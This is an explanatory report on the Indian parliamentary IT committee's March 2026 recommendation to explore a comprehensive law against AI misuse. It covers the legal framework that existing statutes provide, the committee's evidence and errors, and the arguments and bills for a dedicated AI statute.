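# The Indian parliamentary committee's call for an AI law (March 2026) and the dispute over whether India needs one

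## How parliamentary committees work and which Indian laws applied to AI in March 2026

India has no law specifically on artificial intelligence (AI), so police, regulators and courts handle its misuse under general laws on computers, personal data and crime. Whether those laws are enough became a political dispute on 30 March 2026, when Parliament received a report from its Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology. In *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), the committee's legislators asked the government to explore a comprehensive law against the misuse of AI. At the time, the government held that existing laws were enough. In October 2026 the IT minister said that AI now needed regulation and promised a consultation paper, which the ministry had not published by 6 December.

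### Who sits on a standing committee and how it takes evidence

India's Parliament has two houses. Voters elect the Lok Sabha directly, and state legislatures choose most members of the Rajya Sabha. The houses share departmentally related standing committees, each of which oversees particular ministries. Parliament set up the first of these committees in 1993, according to the Ministry of Parliamentary Affairs' *Manual of Parliamentary Procedures in the Government of India*. The committee on communications and information technology covers the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which leads on AI policy.

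The Lok Sabha Secretariat's *Rules of Procedure and Conduct of Business in Lok Sabha* (2024) limits a committee to 31 members. The Speaker of the Lok Sabha picks 21 from that house, and the Chairman of the Rajya Sabha picks 10 from the other. Ministers may not serve. Terms last no more than a year, so a long inquiry can run past the term of the committee that began it. The committee that called for an AI law first heard witnesses on the subject in January 2025, began a new term that September and adopted its report in March 2026. Of its 31 members, 28 stayed on for the new term, including the chair, Nishikant Dubey of the Bharatiya Janata Party, which leads the government. Because the committee is cross-party and has a governing-party chair, its request for an AI law is harder to dismiss as opposition politics.

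The rules give these committees four functions: examining each ministry's spending requests, examining bills that the presiding officers refer to them, considering ministries' annual reports, and considering long-term policy documests referred to them. They may not consider day-to-day administration. The rules don't list inquiries into topics a committee chooses for itself, but committees routinely hold them, and this one wrote in March 2026 that it had itself chosen to examine AI.

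Committees sit in private and can send for people, papers and records, and put witnesses on oath. Under the Lok Sabha Secretariat's *Directions by the Speaker* (2019), outside experts and interested parties may ask to appear. They first submit a written memorandum, which the committee uses to decide whether to call them. A ministry normally sends its Secretary, the most senior civil servant in the department, and the committee can ask for the ministry's views in writing beforehand. However, the government may refuse to produce a document on the ground that disclosure would harm the safety or interest of the State, and the rules give the committee no way to override a refusal.

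Parliamentary staff draft the report, and the members then go through it paragraph by paragraph. The text must be based on "broad consensus", though a member who disagrees may attach a note of dissent. Members may not tell the press what is in the report until the chair presents it to the House.

Under Rule 331N, a committee's report has "persuasive value" and counts as "considered advice", which no minister has to follow. A committee cannot introduce a bill itself; only a minister or an individual member can. Parliament last passed a bill from a member outside the government in 1970, so a committee that wants a new law has to persuade the ministry that would write it.

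### The action-taken procedure

What a committee can insist on is an answer. A ministry ordinarily has three months from the presentation of a report to send "action taken notes", which respond to the recommendations one by one. For the AI report, three months ran out on 30 June 2026. The committee then sorts the replies into four groups:

- recommendations that the government has accepted
- recommendations that the committee drops in light of the reply
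- recommendations that the committee repeats because it does not accept the reply
- recommendations on which the reply is only interim

The committee publishes the result, with comments, as an action-taken report. The minister must also make a statement in the House every six months on how far the ministry has carried out the committee's recommendations.

For example, the same committee presented its original report on MeitY's 2025–26 budget to the Lok Sabha on 21 March 2025, and the ministry replied on 16 June, just inside three months. The Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Action Taken by the Government on the Observations/Recommendations of the Committee* (2025) followed on 19 August. The committee counted eight of its 12 recommendations as accepted and four as awaiting a final answer, and it repeated none. When the ministry reported delays in refurbishing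 its testing laboratories and buying a software-analysis tool, the committee said it was "surprised", called on the ministry to finish within the financial year and asked for another status report, which is about as much as it has the power to do.

A ministry can also "accept" a recommendation without committing to much. One of the eight recommendations was that the ministry explore the feasibility of using AI and other new technologies to speed up a delayed cyber-security project. A ministry can accept a request to explore something by replying that it is doing so, and the request for an AI law is worded just as softly.

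A case closer in subject is the committee's report on citizens' data security and privacy, dated 1 August 2023. According to The Wire's *IT Standing Committee's Review of MeitY's Response to Its Recommendations*, the committee warned MeitY about the misuse of personal data and about outdated provisions in India's main internet statute. The committee published its action-taken report on 8 February 2024. By then India had a data protection Act, which Parliament had passed within ten days of the original report. The committee should not be credited with the Act, since ten days is far too short to draft and pass a major statute. The internet statute is still in place, and its long-planned replacement, the Digital India Act, has not become law.

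### Statutes, rules and guidelines

Both sides of the dispute talk about "existing laws", and the phrase covers texts of quite different force.

A statute, or Act, is a text that both houses of Parliament have passed and the President has signed. It does not always take effect at once, because Parliament often lets the government choose the start date, and the government can bring different sections into force at different times.

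Many Acts also leave the detail to rules, which the government writes under a power the Act grants and publishes in the official gazette. For example, MeitY issued the data protection rules of November 2025 under section 40 of the data protection Act, as Legality Simplified's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* notes. Rules are binding, and a ministry can change them much faster than Parliament can pass a bill. But rules cannot go beyond the power in the parent Act, and a court can strike down a rule that does.

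A ministry can publish guidelines at any time without an Act authorising them, and nobody incurs a penalty merely for ignoring them. The AI Governance Guidelines that MeitY released on 5 November 2025 are of this kind. India's rules for online platforms have the words "Intermediary Guidelines" in their full name, but they are rules, and platforms have to take them seriously.

### The IT Act, the IT Rules and safe harbour

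The Information Technology Act, 2000 (IT Act) is India's main statute on computers, online offences and online platforms, but it does not mention AI. Parliament wrote it chiefly to give electronic records and signatures legal standing. Amendments of 2008 added many of the offences that matter in arguments about AI, including identity theft and cheating by impersonation through a computer. The Act also lets the government order online content blocked on certain grounds, such as national security and public order.

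Section 79 is the central provision for platforms. It covers intermediaries, which are services that store or pass on other people's content, such as telecom companies, search engines, online marketplaces, social networks and messaging apps. It protects them from liability for what their users post, a protection lawyers call safe harbour. Broadly, to qualify, an intermediary must not start the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or alter what it contains. It must also observe "due diligence" and promptly remove unlawful material once it has actual knowledge of it. In *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), the Supreme Court read "actual knowledge" narrowly to mean a court order or a government notification, so a user's complaint is not enough.

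An intermediary that breaks a condition loses its protection from liability, but someone who wants to hold it liable still has to show that it broke some other law.

The IT Rules of 2021 specify what due diligence requires. A platform must publish terms that forbid listed kinds of content, appoint a grievance officer to handle complaints, and take material down within a fixed time after an order. Social media services with more than five million registered users in India have further duties, such as appointing a chief compliance officer who lives in the country. In February 2026 MeitY amended the rules to require labels on AI-made content. The IT Act and the IT Rules were both in force in March 2026 and still are in December.

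### The criminal code

The Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, 2023, replaced the Indian Penal Code of 1860 on 1 July 2024 and was in force throughout 2026. It is India's general criminal code and covers many offences, including cheating, impersonation, forgery, extortion and defamation. Most of these offences depend on what a person did and intended, whatever tool that person used, and the code's definition of a document includes electronic and digital records. Police investigate the offences and criminal courts try them, so the code applies mainly after the event and against particular offenders. It has no licensing or testing scheme for companies that build AI systems.

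### The DPDP Act and its start dates

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 (DPDP Act) governs personal data in digital form. Parliament enacted it on 11 August 2023, according to PIB, the government's press office. Most of its duties fall on the "data fiduciary", whoever decides why and how to process someone's personal data, which could be a bank, a hospital or an AI company. A data fiduciary needs the person's consent except for purposes the Act permits without it, such as responding to a medical emergency. Consent must be free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous, and the person can withdraw it later. The fiduciary must also keep the data secure and report breaches.

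A new body, the Data Protection Board of India, handles enforcement. Penalties run from ₹10,000 to ₹250 crore (2.5 billion rupees), according to an explainer from LexisNexis. The maximum applies to a fiduciary that fails to take reasonable security measures against a breach.

Almost none of this is in force yet. The government is bringing the Act into effect in three stages, and the duties people usually mean when they cite it come last.

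| Part of the DPDP Act | Start date | March 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions, creation of the Board, rule-making powers | 13 November 2025 | In force | In force |
| Registration of consent managers | 13 November 2026 | Not in force | In force |
| Consent and other duties of data fiduciaries, individuals' rights, the Board's general inquiry and penalty powers | 13 May 2027 | Not in force | Not in force |

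These dates come from the International Bar Association's *The practicalities of implementing India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act*. MeitY confirmed the last of them in a statement of 14 November 2026, which IANS carried in *Personal data protection* (2026). Other accounts differ by a day, which does not affect the dispute. The Delhi government's *Phased Implementation under Rule 1(2) of the Digital Personal Data Protection Rules* gives the 14th of each month, and Mondaq's *India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act* gives the 12th for the second and third steps.

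A larger discrepancy concerns when enforcement begins. Hogan Lovells' *India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 brought into force* lists investigations and adjudication among the provisions that took effect immediately, whereas MeitY's statement puts the Board's inquiry and penalty processes in May 2027. The ministry's date is safer to rely on, since most of the duties the Board would enforce do not start before then either.

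The only step that took effect in 2026 was a modest one, the registration of consent managers. A consent manager is a company that runs a platform on which people can give, review and withdraw their consent to various data fiduciaries. It needs a net worth of at least ₹2 crore (20 million rupees) and must register with the Board. Verma (2026), in *DPDP Dilemma*, asked with good reason whether the Board was ready for the applicants. MeitY had invited applications for a chairperson and four members on 6 May 2026. An official told Hindustan Times that the appointments were still not final on 14 November, the day the ministry announced that companies could apply to the Board (*Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members*, 2026). The sections that create the Board had by then been in force for a year.

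Section 43A of the IT Act, which is older and much narrower than the DPDP Act, was in force in March 2026 and still is. It makes a company pay compensation if its negligence in securing sensitive personal data causes someone a loss. Rules made under it in 2011 also require consent before a company collects such data, which includes passwords, health records and biometrics. The DPDP Act will remove Section 43A when the new Act's duties begin in May 2027.

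## What the committee's report recommends and how it was made

The Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology took about 14 hours of evidence on AI, nearly all of it from civil servants. Its call for a law takes up half a sentence in the last of 29 paragraphs of recommendations. Some press coverage made the call sound firmer and better argued than it is.

### Who the committee heard

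The committee published minutes of each sitting, with attendance lists and a short account of the discussion.

| Date | Length | Members present | Witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 January 2025 | 2 h 7 min | 17 | MeitY and its translation service Bhashini; NASSCOM; Amazon Web Services |
| 5 March 2025 | 2 h 31 min | 12 | MeitY; renewable energy; financial services; revenue |
| 26 June 2025 | 3 h 10 min | 16 | MeitY; home affairs; defence; power |
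| 5 January 2026 | 3 h 8 min | 16 | MeitY; telecommunications; tourism; culture; legal affairs; agriculture; sports |
| 27 January 2026 | 3 h 15 min | 16 | MeitY; civil aviation; corporate affairs; personnel; revenue; tax and investigation agencies |
| 27 March 2026 | 30 min | 10 | None (adoption of the report) |

The only witnesses from outside government were NASSCOM, the trade association of India's software industry, and Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business. Both have a commercial interest in how India regulates AI. They spoke at the first sitting, but the report's introduction lists only MeitY for that day, and only the minutes record their appearance.

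Nobody on the witness lists came from a university, a consumer group or an organisation that works with victims of fraud or deepfakes. The Ministry of Women and Child Development did not appear either, even though the committee later cited the protection of women and children as a reason to act. The committee thanked only ministries for written evidence.

Most officials spent their time describing how their own departments use AI. The Department of Sports talked about scouting talent, and the tax authorities talked about finding fraud in returns. The Department of Legal Affairs, which advises the government on law, described a tool for assessing how well advocates perform. The minutes record no comment from the department on whether India needs an AI law.

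Members raised legal questions, though these appear in the minutes only as items in long lists. In January 2025 they asked about copyright, bias and possible changes to the IT Rules. In June they asked about obscene AI-made videos. They also asked about amending the Indian Penal Code to cover AI crimes, although a new criminal code had replaced it almost a year earlier. In January 2026 they asked about a framework for regulating AI.

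The committee also asked MeitY whether India had a central AI law. The ministry replied that existing laws dealt adequately with risks such as bias and misinformation, but the Home Ministry told the committee that India still needed to enact rules for AI. The minutes record no discussion of this disagreement.

Dubey, the chair, said that the committee would present suggestions and that the government would "then make a decision", according to *Parliamentary Panel Deliberates AI Impact, Report Due in Budget Session*, a news story about the sitting of 5 January 2026. Asianet Newsable's *Parliamentary panel on IT to present report on AI in Budget Session* (2026) reported the same evening that the committee planned to finish during the Budget Session. The committee finished on schedule.

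On 27 March 2026 ten of the committee's 30 serving members (one seat was vacant) met at 10:00 to consider the draft. They adopted it "with slight modifications" and finished by 10:30. The published report has 229 pages before the appendices. Members could have read the draft beforehand, but the meeting allowed only about a minute for each paragraph of recommendations, and a careful reading would have caught some of the mistakes in the recommendations. No member attached a note of dissent. Telecom Live's *Parliamentary panel calls for comprehensive AI law* reported that the committee met MeitY officials that Friday to adopt the report, but the minutes list only members and parliamentary staff. Parliament received the report on 30 March.

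### What Part II contains

Part I of the report fills 200 pages, mostly with the ministries' written answers to the committee's questions. Part II, which is 29 pages, contains the committee's own observations and recommendations, which the government has to answer.

In most paragraphs of Part II, the committee restates at length what a ministry told it, then adds a sentence or two of its own, usually mild. In 13 of the 29 paragraphs it expresses a hope, for instance that people will find it easy to file tax returns. In 12 it asks a ministry to keep it informed of progress (one paragraph does both). It uses the stronger word "urge" in only three paragraphs. One is about labels on AI-made content, and another is about using AI against illegal immigration. The third is the conclusion, where the committee urges the government to expand AI education and to explore a law.

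In paragraph 3, the report's most general passage on regulation, the committee favours "guard rails that are commensurate for different AI systems and applications", which suggests stricter rules for riskier uses. It wants MeitY to encourage research, start-ups, standards, "stringent monitoring", transparency and accountability. It does not say which uses are risky, who should monitor them or whether these measures need a statute.

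The recommendations on crime are more concrete, but they concern tools and administration. The committee asks for updates on software that detects mule accounts, which fraudsters use to move stolen money, and on an app for reporting cybercrime. It also hopes that the Home Ministry will soon open Surakshini, a planned centre against sexual abuse material. The centre would keep a shared database of digital fingerprints of known abusive images, so that platforms could block attempts to upload them again. The Home Ministry was already working on all three projects. On autonomous weapons, the committee asks only how the Defence Ministry will handle the challenges. It doesn't comment in Part II on police plans to give individuals risk scores.

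The committee also didn't use the figures it had on AI safety spending. The IndiaAI Mission, the government's five-year programme to develop AI in India, has a budget of ₹10,371.92 crore (about 104 billion rupees). Its "Safe & Trusted AI" component, which pays for work on problems such as bias and deepfake detection, gets ₹20.46 crore, or 0.2 per cent. Part I of the report includes this breakdown, which MeitY supplied, but Part II repeats the total without it. The committee was worried about misuse and could easily have asked for a larger safety budget, which the government could have provided without a new AI law.

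### The request for a comprehensive law

Paragraph 29, the conclusion, begins with scholarships, university courses and AI labs. The committee then notes that several countries have "stringent and binding laws" to prevent the misuse of AI. It acknowledges that the government is already taking measures against AI-enabled financial fraud, intimidation and deepfakes, and to protect innocent people, "especially women and children", but it urges ministers to "explore the possibility of a comprehensive legislation" against misuse and to consider age restrictions. The rest is about the benefits of AI for health care, farming, industry and infrastructure.

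The committee therefore wants a law because other countries have one and because people need protection from fraud, intimidation and deepfakes. It does little to support either reason. It names no country or foreign statute in its conclusion. When Dubey opened the sitting of 5 January 2026, he cited Stanford University figures on how many countries had passed AI laws, but those figures do not show whether the laws work.

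The argument from fraud and deepfakes does not show that India needs a new statute. In Part II, the committee lists offences in the IT Act that the Home Ministry says already cover identity theft, impersonation and deepfake pornography. The committee does not identify a harm that those offences miss, or one that the authorities cannot deal with under them. It comes closest in paragraph 19, where it recalls asking how mule accounts "escaped the ambit of laws". The Home Ministry answered by describing detection tools and cooperation between banks, and the committee did not return to the legal point.

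The committee asked for a law that is both "comprehensive" and aimed at "misuse", so it is unclear how broad a law it had in mind. "Misuse" most naturally means using AI to do harm, as a fraudster does with a cloned voice. The word fits less well when a bank uses AI for an ordinary purpose and the system gets the answer wrong, for example by rejecting loan applicants from one community. A law against misuse in the narrow sense could be a short list of new offences. A law that also covered the bank would need duties for the companies that build and use AI systems, such as testing them before release.

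Paragraph 29 contains very little detail from which to draft a bill. The committee does not define AI or misuse, or say whether duties should fall on developers, businesses that use AI, platforms or individual users. It proposes no regulator or penalties, and sets no date by which the government should finish exploring a comprehensive law. In paragraph 18, the committee hoped that Parliament would soon pass the Digital India Act, but it does not say whether that Act would be the comprehensive law or an addition to it.

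Drafting bills is not the committee's job, and a cross-party group can agree on a vague request more easily than on a detailed one. But because the request is vague, people who want very different laws can all cite the report in support.

### Age restrictions

The committee also asked the government to explore whether "age restrictions for certain platforms could be an option" to protect people from the misuse of AI. It named no age or platform and did not say how platforms would check users' ages. Part II contains nothing else on the idea, and the minutes list no questions about age limits at any of the five evidence sittings. The request may reflect a wider concern in Parliament, since *Parliamentary Panel Deliberates AI Impact, Report Due in Budget Session* mentioned cross-party support for child safety online.

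"Certain platforms" could mean social media, or chatbots and image generators. An age limit on social media would keep some children away from the deepfakes and scams that circulate there. It would do less to prevent AI-made sexual images of children, which the Home Ministry called a particular concern, because the people who make them may be adults who found the original photographs elsewhere. An age limit on image generators might stop some teenagers from making fake images of their classmates, but it wouldn't stop adult offenders either. Neither limit would protect adults from voice-cloning scams.

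A platform that enforces an age limit has to check adults as well as children, which usually means collecting identity documents, face scans or other proof of age from everyone. This reduces users' privacy, and the committee does not discuss it in Part II.

From May 2027, India's DPDP Act will require companies to get verifiable consent from a parent or guardian before processing the personal data of anyone under 18. This rule leaves the decision to parents, whereas an age restriction would normally take it away from them. The committee did not ask in its recommendations whether parental consent would be enough, though that is an obvious question to settle first.

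### Press accounts compared with the text

Telecom Live correctly reported that the committee wanted the government to explore a comprehensive law, but described it as a law "to regulate AI", which is broader than a law to prevent misuse. *Impact of Emergence of AI and Related Issues* (Toppo, 2026), a two-page summary for the non-profit PRS Legislative Research, is closer to the committee's wording. It lists three recommendations on misuse, all of which are in the committee's text: to speed up the draft changes to the IT Rules, to explore a comprehensive law, and to explore age restrictions.

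Some other coverage went further, reporting that the committee had found the IT Act and the DPDP Act inadequate and had linked this to India's more than 900 million internet users. The argument is reasonable, since a gap in the law does more damage when more people are online, but the committee does not make it in Part II.

The statements about both Acts that the committee repeats there are favourable. In paragraph 7 it relays MeitY's description of the IT Act and the IT Rules as a "stringent framework" against harmful content. In paragraph 18 it relays the Home Ministry's view that the DPDP Act will help to prevent unlawful profiling and discrimination by AI systems. The request for a new law suggests that members may have thought existing law fell short, but Part II contains no reasoned finding that it does.

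The figure of 900 million users comes from Part I, where it appears in a list of India's advantages, under the heading "Rising Digitisation and Data Potential", to show the size of the market. CIO&Leader's *India is betting $1.3 billion on AI* also cited it as one of the country's strengths.

The same CIO&Leader article misreports MeitY's evidence on jobs by saying that AI could displace 38 million of them. MeitY's evidence in Part I is that AI will transform around 38 million jobs by 2030. A transformed job may or may not survive, so the figure is not a count of expected job losses. MeitY also cites an estimate from the consultancy EY that AI will fully automate 24 per cent of tasks and assist with another 42 per cent.

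### A recommendation that was out of date

The committee's firmest recommendation on deepfakes was obsolete when members adopted it. In paragraph 7 of Part II, the committee urges MeitY to speed up what it calls draft amendments to the IT Rules, which would require labels on AI-made content. MeitY had published the final amendments on 10 February 2026, and they took effect on 20 February, five weeks before the committee adopted the report. The committee knew this, because paragraph 42 of Part I reproduces a MeitY reply that gives both dates and summarises the new rules.

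The likely cause is copying from an old document. Part I also contains an earlier MeitY reply, written while the ministry was still inviting comments on the draft, and much of paragraph 7 repeats it almost word for word. The paragraph keeps the old requirement that platforms remind users of their terms once a year, which the amendments had changed to every three months.

Part II contains other similar slips. The government's library has "more than 1000 datasets" in paragraph 4 and over 10,000 in paragraph 6. In paragraph 8 the committee asks what became of a draft report on AI governance, just after describing the AI Governance Guidelines that followed it. Toppo repeated the error of calling the labelling rules drafts.

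The committee recommended exploring a law without considering, in Part II, whether the new labelling rules might be enough. This weakens the report as evidence on deepfakes, because any judgement about whether India needs a new statute has to start from the rules that platforms must already follow.

In August 2026, The Week (2026) covered the same committee's action-taken report on fake news. The committee welcomed proposed legal changes on deepfakes and AI-generated misinformation and wanted the government to bring them to Parliament as soon as possible. In its reply to the committee, MeitY had again described draft amendments that would give platforms more responsibility. The ministry may have meant a later set of changes, or the committee may have been working from a reply written before February. If the drafts were amendments to the IT Rules, MeitY could bring them into force itself,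 as it had in February.

### The economic forecasts

In paragraph 3 of Part II, the committee repeats MeitY's forecasts that AI will add USD 450–500 billion to the Indian economy by 2025, "accounting for 10%" of a target GDP of USD 5 trillion, and USD 967 billion by 2035.

Paragraph 4 of Part I gives the forecast of USD 967 billion as 10 per cent of GDP, which would require a GDP of roughly USD 9.7 trillion. With a GDP of USD 5 trillion, USD 967 billion would be about 19 per cent, and only the smaller forecast of USD 500 billion would be 10 per cent.

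The smaller forecast was also out of date. In March 2026 the committee printed it as though 2025 still lay ahead, when it could have asked whether AI had added USD 450 billion or more.

In Part I, MeitY gave a third estimate, which it attributed to the Reserve Bank of India, EY and Accenture, that AI could add up to USD 359–438 billion by the early 2030s. The three estimates probably come from separate studies that measure different things, such as extra output in a single year and total extra output over several years. If they all measured the same thing, AI would have added more by 2025 than it will have added several years later, and the gain would then more than double by 2035. The committee does not say in paragraph 3 which studies its figures come from or what they measure.

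The committee's call for a law does not depend on these forecasts. They matter more to those who warn that regulation could cost India a large economic gain, because the report gives no reliable figure for that gain.

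## The case for a dedicated AI law

The Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology gave few reasons for wanting an AI law, so the detailed case for one comes from others. Digital-rights groups, legal writers, legislators from both sides of Parliament and two other parliamentary committees have asked for new legislation, though they don't all want the same law.

The Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF), an Indian digital-rights group, made one of the fullest arguments in November 2025 in *Green Light for AI, Orange for Rights*, an analysis of the AI Governance Guidelines published in The Wire. IFF called the guidelines an "industrial strategy that is more complete than the rights framework that should accompany it". It objected in particular to the principle that, other things being equal, responsible innovation should come before cautionary restraint. Officials who follow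 that principle will tend to let a company release a system when they are unsure whether it is safe.

### Developers who fall outside the existing duties

Narendran (2026) explains in *India AI Note* that, without an AI statute, lawyers look at the effects of a particular use and ask which general law covers them. The most important duties fall on intermediaries, under the IT Rules, and on data fiduciaries, under the DPDP Act. According to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in India*, the labelling rules of February 2026 imposed India's first binding duties specific to AI, but only on intermediaries.

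An AI developer may be neither an intermediary under the IT Rules nor a data fiduciary under the DPDP Act. Suppose a company trains a model to score loan applicants and sells it to banks, which run it on their own computers. The company doesn't store or pass on other people's content, so it isn't an intermediary. The banks decide why and how to process their applicants' data, so they are the data fiduciaries. If the model gives unfairly low scores to people from certain districts, the developer may have broken no duty under either, even after the DPDP Act takes full effect in May 2027. The developer might be a fiduciary for personal data it used in training, but that would oblige it to handle the data properly, not to check whether the scores were fair.

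Such a company still has to honour its contracts and obey criminal and consumer law, so calling it unregulated would be an exaggeration. But none of these obligations requires the developer to look for the fault before selling the model, so a narrower version of the supporters' argument holds.

Chatbots raise a different problem, because they compose their own answers instead of carrying other people's words. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, which covers Parliament's 2026 Monsoon Session, lists intermediary status among the basic legal questions India still has to answer. Chatbot companies may escape the duties in the IT Rules if they are not intermediaries, but they may try to claim safe harbour for their chatbots' answers if they are.

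### Testing, incident reports and explanations

Supporters also point out that no Indian statute requires AI companies in general to test a system before release, report serious failures, or explain an automated decision to the person it affects.

MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) gives India's AI Safety Institute the job of doing research, drafting standards and testing systems for safety, but the guidelines are not binding, so developers can refuse to have their models tested. Companies must report cyber-attacks to CERT-In, the government's cyber-security agency, but they have no equivalent duty to report a hiring system that wrongly rejects people for months if no hacker was involved.

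In some sectors, a regulator has already made rules without waiting for an AI law. Since 1 April 2026 the stock-market regulator, SEBI, has required sellers of trading algorithms to work through a registered broker. Stock exchanges must run simulations to test how the algorithms behave and be able to cut them off immediately, according to Khaitan & Co's *Global AI Brief* (2026). SEBI did this without an AI statute, which suggests that the case for one is weaker where a strong regulator exists. The case is stronger for recruitment software, for example, which has no comparable regulator.

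### Who is in charge, and what a court can enforce

Several bodies regulate parts of AI, but none has overall responsibility. In April 2026, CERT-In warned companies about AI-driven cyber-attacks, and the Election Commission told platforms to act on misleading AI-made content within three hours of being notified. On 13 April the government created the AI Governance and Economic Group, chaired by the IT minister, to coordinate policy across ministries. The group can look for gaps in the law and issue guidelines, but Khaitan & Co describe it as a coordinating body that doesn't investigate complaints or fine companies.

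Before this arrangement existed, IFF had objected that all the bodies proposed in the guidelines would be administratively tied to MeitY, with no independent legal mandate and no clear power to halt a harmful system, particularly one run by the government. It also wanted guaranteed seats for civil society and affected communities, but the members Khaitan & Co lists are all from government.

The guidelines rely on voluntary commitments such as transparency reports and outside audits. As IFF reads them, MeitY would consider making some of these mandatory only if they proved inadequate over the following nine to 12 months. That period ended by November 2026 at the latest. In the meantime, someone harmed by an AI system cannot win a case merely by showing that a company ignored the guidelines.

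Indian judges have sometimes stepped in when legislation was missing. In 1997 the Supreme Court laid down rules against sexual harassment at work, which applied until Parliament passed a statute in 2013. A petitioner asked the court to do something similar for the use of AI by the central and state governments. On 13 August 2026 the court declined and asked the central government to consider the request (Shrivastava, 2026, *Supreme Court Declines Plea Seeking Regulation Of AI Use*). The decision makes it less likely that the courts will supply general rules, which adds to the case for legislation.

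### Why supporters want Parliament to decide

MeitY could impose some of the missing duties by amending the IT Rules, but supporters of a statute object to relying on this on democratic grounds. Members of Parliament debate and vote on a bill before it becomes law, whereas they usually see a ministry's rules only after the ministry has made them. Parliament can then modify or annul the rules, but it rarely does.

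The rules can affect basic rights. In February 2026 IFF and the Center for the Study of Organized Hate published a joint report, *AI Governance at the Edge of Democratic Backsliding*. The report's concerns include a new rule giving platforms three hours to disable access to synthetic content deemed "unlawful", according to Newslaundry's *Ahead of AI summit, report raises concerns about India's AI governance* (2026). With so little time, a platform may well remove lawful satire to be safe. If Parliament had to approve such a limit, MPs could at least ask the minister to defend it in public.

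IFF also wants AI law to be based explicitly on the constitutional rights to equality, free expression and privacy. It objects that the guidelines treat unfairness as a lapse in "responsible innovation" when it may be a legal wrong. The joint report warns that religious minorities, Dalit and Adivasi communities, and sexual and gender minorities could suffer most without binding safeguards, according to Madhyamam's *Proposed AI framework may entrench bias against minorities, groups caution* (2026).

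The democratic argument is more political than legal, since properly made rules are also binding. A vote in Parliament doesn't guarantee careful scrutiny. The DPDP Act, for example, passed both houses within a week of its introduction in August 2023.

### Two other committees that asked for new statutes

*Standing Committee Report Summary* (Pajnoo, 2025), written for PRS Legislative Research, covers a report on cybercrime that the Standing Committee on Home Affairs presented on 20 August 2025. The committee found that India's cybercrime provisions are spread over several statutes, which makes the work of police and courts harder. It recommended a single cybercrime law that would define the offences, deal with emerging technologies and carry strong penalties.

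It also wanted to amend the IT Act to require intermediaries to compensate victims for harm caused by their inaction. This would be a substantial change, since losing safe harbour does not by itself make a platform liable to a victim.

The Committee on the Empowerment of Women reported on 23 March 2026, a week before the IT committee. Unlike the IT committee, it heard from social media companies, including Google and Meta, and from the Cyber Peace Foundation, a non-profit that works on online safety. It asked the government for a "structured, time-bound examination" of a comprehensive cybercrime law, according to Sharma's (2026) *Summary Of The Fourth Report Of The Parliamentary Committee*. The law would bring offences together, set out intermediaries' liability and require support for victims, without replacing existing statutes. This request is firmer and more detailed than the IT committee's.

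However, much of what the women's committee found concerns enforcement. States reported shortages of cyber investigators, forensic analysts and specialist prosecutors, and some police stations struggled to preserve digital evidence. Platforms left harmful material online for long periods even though existing rules set deadlines for removing it. A new statute could set up a compensation scheme, but it wouldn't help a victim whose local police had lost the evidence.

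In the eight months to March 2026, three parliamentary committees asked the government to consider new statutes. Only the IT committee asked for an AI law. The other two wanted general cybercrime laws, which would cover fraud by ordinary telephone script as well as fraud by cloned voice.

### What a law might contain

MeitY's consultation paper is still delayed, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026), so the closest things to a draft national law are bills from individual members of Parliament. Few such bills are even debated, but they set out supporters' ideas more specifically than a committee report does.

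Two of the bills cover AI in general. Sandosh Kumar P of the opposition Communist Party of India introduced the first on 26 July 2024 (Rajya Sabha, 2024). Shah (2025), in *Regulatory Update*, describes its contents. Bharti Pardhi of the governing Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) introduced the second in the Lok Sabha in December 2025. Thyagarajan, in *Bill in Parliament proposes penalties of upto ₹5 crore*, and SCC Online, in *Artificial Intelligence (Ethics and Accountability) Bill 2025*, describe its provisions. It would apply to developers, deployers and users of AI systems (Digital Policy Alert, *Artificial Intelligence (Ethics and Accountability) Bill*).

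| | Kumar's bill (2024) | Pardhi's bill (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcer | A new authority with a chairperson and two members, and powers like a civil court's | An Ethics Committee with members from government, industry, academia and civil society |
| Enforcer reports to | Parliament | Central government |
| High-risk uses | The authority could prohibit them; deepfakes are the example given | Review before deployment in law enforcement, credit and employment; prior approval for surveillance |
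| Developers' duties | Left to the authority's regulatory frameworks | Disclose a system's purpose, limits and data sources; give reasons for decisions; audit for bias; withdraw seriously biased systems until fixed |
| Penalties | None in Shah's summary | Fines of up to ₹5 crore (50 million rupees), loss of licence, possible criminal liability for repeat violations |

Pardhi's bill comes closer to filling the gap in the loan example, because it would require the developer to disclose how it trained the model and to audit it for bias. The Ethics Committee would also have to review the model before the bank could use it. That one committee would have to review systems for banks, employers and police forces across India, so it would probably need a very large staff or a rule that exempts minor systems.

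Some of the wording also needs work. Thyagarajan reports that systems in these areas must not discriminate on the basis of race, religion or gender. SCC Online describes a weaker rule, that decisions must not be based only on those characteristics. This would let a lender count an applicant's religion against them as long as it also considered their income. Neither account mentions caste, and leaving it out would be a serious omission in an Indian law against discrimination. The maximum fine is one-fiftieth of the maximum under the DPDP Act and would have little effect on a large technology company.

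Kumar's bill would leave most of the difficult decisions to an authority of three people. Shah notes that the bill sets no timetable for creating the authority and does not specify its funding. Shah also says the authority's decisions would override inconsistent provisions in existing laws, but the bill may mean only that the Act itself would take priority over older laws, as Indian statutes often provide. If the authority's decisions did have this power, an appointed body could set aside what Parliament had enacted, which is the opposite of what the democratic argument calls for.

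Compensation gets little attention in the accounts of either bill. Under Pardhi's bill, people could complain to the Ethics Committee, which could investigate and recommend penalties or remedies. The home affairs committee's proposal is clearer about who should pay a victim, but it covers only intermediaries, so it would not help a loan applicant rejected by a faulty model.

Pattanaik (2026), in *From Guidelines to Law*, an opinion article for the Review of Democracy, suggests that India borrow the risk-based design of the European Union's AI Act, which places heavier duties on riskier uses. A film-recommendation system might then need no review, while a system that screens job applicants would need testing. This would solve much of the workload problem in Pardhi's bill. Pattanaik also wants the same standard for the state as for business, and argues that the content of an Indian AI law matters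 more than whether one passes.

### Where supporters disagree

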